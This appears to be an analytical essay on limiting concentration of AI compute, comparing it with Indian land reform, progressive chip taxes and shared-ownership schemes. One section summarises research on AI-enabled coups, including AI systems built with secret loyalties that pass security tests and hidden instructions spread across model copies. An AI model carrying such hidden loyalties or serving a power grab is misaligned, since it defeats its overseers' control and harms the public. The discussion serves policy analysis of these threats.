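*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing authority over AI among many bodies that check one another, to balance the power of people, the state, companies and AI systems themselves. It treats AI systems as a fourth holder of power because they increasingly make consequential decisions. The paper does not discuss ownership caps, but its approach suggests a way to limit the office that enforces one. One agency could keep the register, courts could decide who counts as one owner, and the surplus could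 be auctioned to anyone below the cap. Dividing the work this way would slow enforcement. The Escorts Farms case, in which courts, commissioners and local officials all checked one another, took 42 years.

Their fourth holder of power also raises a problem that dividing chips differently would not solve. If fifteen owners all ran copies of the same model, a flaw or hidden instruction in it would affect all fifteen.

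### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. In the past, anyone who attempted this needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal could stop him. The authors describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
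- The leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into systems that others then use, such as military robots that pass every security test.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that far exceeds human ability at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

A cap on chips would help most against the risk that one group gains abilities nobody else can match or detect. That is less likely if no project has much more compute than the next, though a secret advance in methods could still give one group such a lead.

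Against secret loyalties, it matters more how many suppliers the government uses. The authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose an army relies on three, and each has a 5 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

and the chance that all three have is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Having more suppliers therefore makes the army safer only if a single disloyal system can't succeed alone, for example because the other two would detect or stop it. Proxies would ruin this protection. If one person secretly controlled all three suppliers, the chance that all of them were disloyal would go back up to 5 percent.

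The first route is through the state, and a cap on companies could make matters worse. Most governments would exempt their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. If the cap held everyone else to a million chips, a president with five million would have no rival of comparable size. Davidson and his co-authors think political leaders, as well as company executives, might plot to seize power, and they want rules on how governments use advanced AI as well as closer oversight of the companies. They would also give several parties access to the strongest systems, so that those who oversee the executive are not far weaker than it is. A cap meant to spread power would have to count the government's chips too, or at least be paired with independent access to comparable systems for the legislature and the courts.

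### More developers and faster racing

A cap that produced more developers could also make AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. In the model, additional teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind if it did the same.

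Supporters of a cap can reply that the leading companies are already racing, so going from four rivals to eight may change the race less than going from one to two. The cap would also slow each company. With half the chips, the same experiments take twice as long, and no company could speed up by buying ten times its current compute.

A third reply is that the pace of development needs its own limit, however many companies there are. *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence while dozens of companies catch up. This could work if they all obeyed the limit, but an agreement among twenty developers is harder to reach and to check than one among four.

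The disagreement is about the value of a large lead. People who mainly fear accidents want the leader to have time to be careful, while those more worried about a coup fear the leader could use that time to seize power. A monopoly is safer than a race only if the monopolist uses its lead for caution and nobody uses it to take power.

### What tenancy reform did that ceilings did not

India tried several kinds of land reform at once, which lets researchers compare them. Besley and Burgess (2000), in *Land reform, poverty reduction and growth*, used data on the sixteen main states from 1958 to 1992. They counted the laws each state passed to protect tenants, to abolish rent-collecting intermediaries between farmers and the state, to cap landholdings, and to consolidate scattered plots. Poverty fell in states that passed laws of the first two kinds, but laws on land caps and consolidation had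 no such effect.

This comparison shows that some other reforms helped the poor under the same weak enforcement, while ceilings did not. It cannot show whether an obeyed ceiling would spread power, because it measures poverty rather than power, and because it counts laws, and India's ceiling laws moved little land.

West Bengal's tenancy reform shows how this can work. A 1955 law had already given sharecroppers, who pay rent as a share of the crop, a right to stay on the land they farmed. It failed because landlords could evict tenants by claiming they wanted to farm the land themselves, and because tenants had to register on their own while landlords threatened them. In 1977 the new Left Front government closed most of these loopholes. It then launched Operation Barga, in which officials went from village to village to register tenants. A registered tenant could stay for life and pass the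 tenancy to his children, and he owed the landlord no more than 25 percent of the crop. Registration rose from 15 percent of sharecroppers in 1978 to 65 percent in 1993.

Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, explain why this could raise output. In simplified form, a tenant who keeps a share s of the crop chooses the effort

e = s/c

where c reflects how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. A poor tenant with no better offer gets half the crop in their model, because that is the most profitable split for the landlord. If the law guarantees him three-quarters, his effort rises by half. The effect of secure tenure is less clear. It encourages a tenant to invest in the land, but it also takes away the landlord's threat to evict him after a poor harvest.

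They tested this by comparing West Bengal with neighbouring Bangladesh, which had no such reform, and by comparing districts within West Bengal. In the second comparison, a district where registration was ten percentage points higher had rice yields about 4 percent higher the next year. They also found that tenants who could have registered but did not still negotiated better terms, because the right to register improved their bargaining position.

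Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, thought these gains were too large to have come from a programme that covered about 6 percent of farmland. Using records from individual farms, they estimated that the programme raised average yields by about 5 percent, a quarter of the earlier estimate. Much of this increase came from farms without tenants, so the reform must have changed something across the whole village, perhaps wages, credit or local politics. Subsidised loans, local irrigation, and kits of seed, fertiliser and pesticide each had a larger effect than tenant registration. Similarly, a right to rent chips may do little for a small developer who has no data, engineers or money.

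The protection also reduced efficiency, and the loss grew over time. Tenants could leave their rights to their children but could not sublet the land, so it could not easily pass to someone who would farm it better. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?*, which draws on a listing of 96,000 households, puts the resulting loss of efficiency at 25 percent or more. As in the Philippines, a ban on transfers protected poor recipients and stopped large owners from buying them out, but lowered output.

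### How proxies would attack the alternatives

The nearest equivalent of tenancy reform for compute is a right to rent chips on fair terms. If Banerjee and colleagues are right about bargaining, such a right could help small developers even if few ever used it, because a cloud company would know they could. But it would have the same weak point as West Bengal's first law. A cloud company could claim it needed its spare chips for its own research, as landlords claimed to want their fields for their own use. It could also move its AI business into a subsidiary, rent to it at the published price and quietly return the money through another contract. And if the law reserved some capacity for small customers, a large one could apply through twenty small companies.

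Taxes give owners a different reason to split. Suppose a state taxes each owner's first 100,000 chips at 1 percent of their value a year and any further chips at 5 percent, and a company has 300,000 chips worth $30,000 each.

| Owners on paper | Progressive tax a year | Flat tax of 3.67% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $330 million | $330 million |
| 2 | $210 million | $330 million |
| 3 | $90 million | $330 million |

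Owners could escape the flat tax only by hiding chips or moving them abroad. Under the progressive tax, two proxies would save the company $240 million a year and, with the costs assumed earlier, cost about $140 million, so splitting would pay for itself within a year unless officials were likely to discover it. The incentive to split is still smaller than under a cap, because the company would save just under $1 billion over four years, whereas a cap of 100,000 with no payment for the surplus would take chips worth $6 billion. The progressive tax needs the same kind of aggregation rules as a cap, but they could be weaker. The flat tax hardly needs them, but the largest owner would remain the largest unless the state spent the revenue on compute for others.

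Public compute adds owners and users without taking anything from existing ones. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration that used public access to a supercomputer to train a large, openly licensed language model. Companies could use proxies to obtain public compute, either by applying through a university laboratory they fund or by founding ten start-ups to collect ten allowances. The economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work the article builds on, found that lasting shared resources tend to have clear rules on who belongs and monitors who are users or answer to users. Researchers waiting for computer time have a reason to report a false applicant, much as Japanese tenants had a reason to report a landlord. A ministry that allocates the machines could also favour its friends.

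Shared ownership leaves the chips where they are and changes who profits. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), by RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of common ownership, notes that OpenAI has itself proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. It warns against handing shares to individuals. When Russia did this with state companies in the 1990s, well-connected buyers soon acquired the shares cheaply and became oligarchs. RadicalxChange prefers a collective fund, though it admits that such funds become less trustworthy as they grow, and that people who receive a dividend from AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

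RadicalxChange also describes a scheme in which a developer names a price for its most capable model, pays a yearly fee based on that price, and must sell the model to anyone who offers that price. Suppose the model is worth V to the developer, which names a lower price P. At a fee rate of t, the developer saves t(V − P) a year but loses V − P if someone buys the model. It therefore gains on average by understating the price whenever the yearly chance of a sale is below t. With a fee of 5 percent, a developer that names $4 billion for a model worth $10 billion saves $300 million a year and would lose $6 billion in a sale, so it breaks even if the yearly chance of a sale is 5 percent.

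A developer could defeat this by having a proxy, such as a friendly company, buy the model at the low price before a real rival did. Taiwan avoided that problem when it used self-declared values for land between 1954 and 1977, because only the state could force a sale. The same rule for AI would let a government force any company, including one it disliked, to sell its model at the declared price. The developer might also keep a copy of the model it sold.
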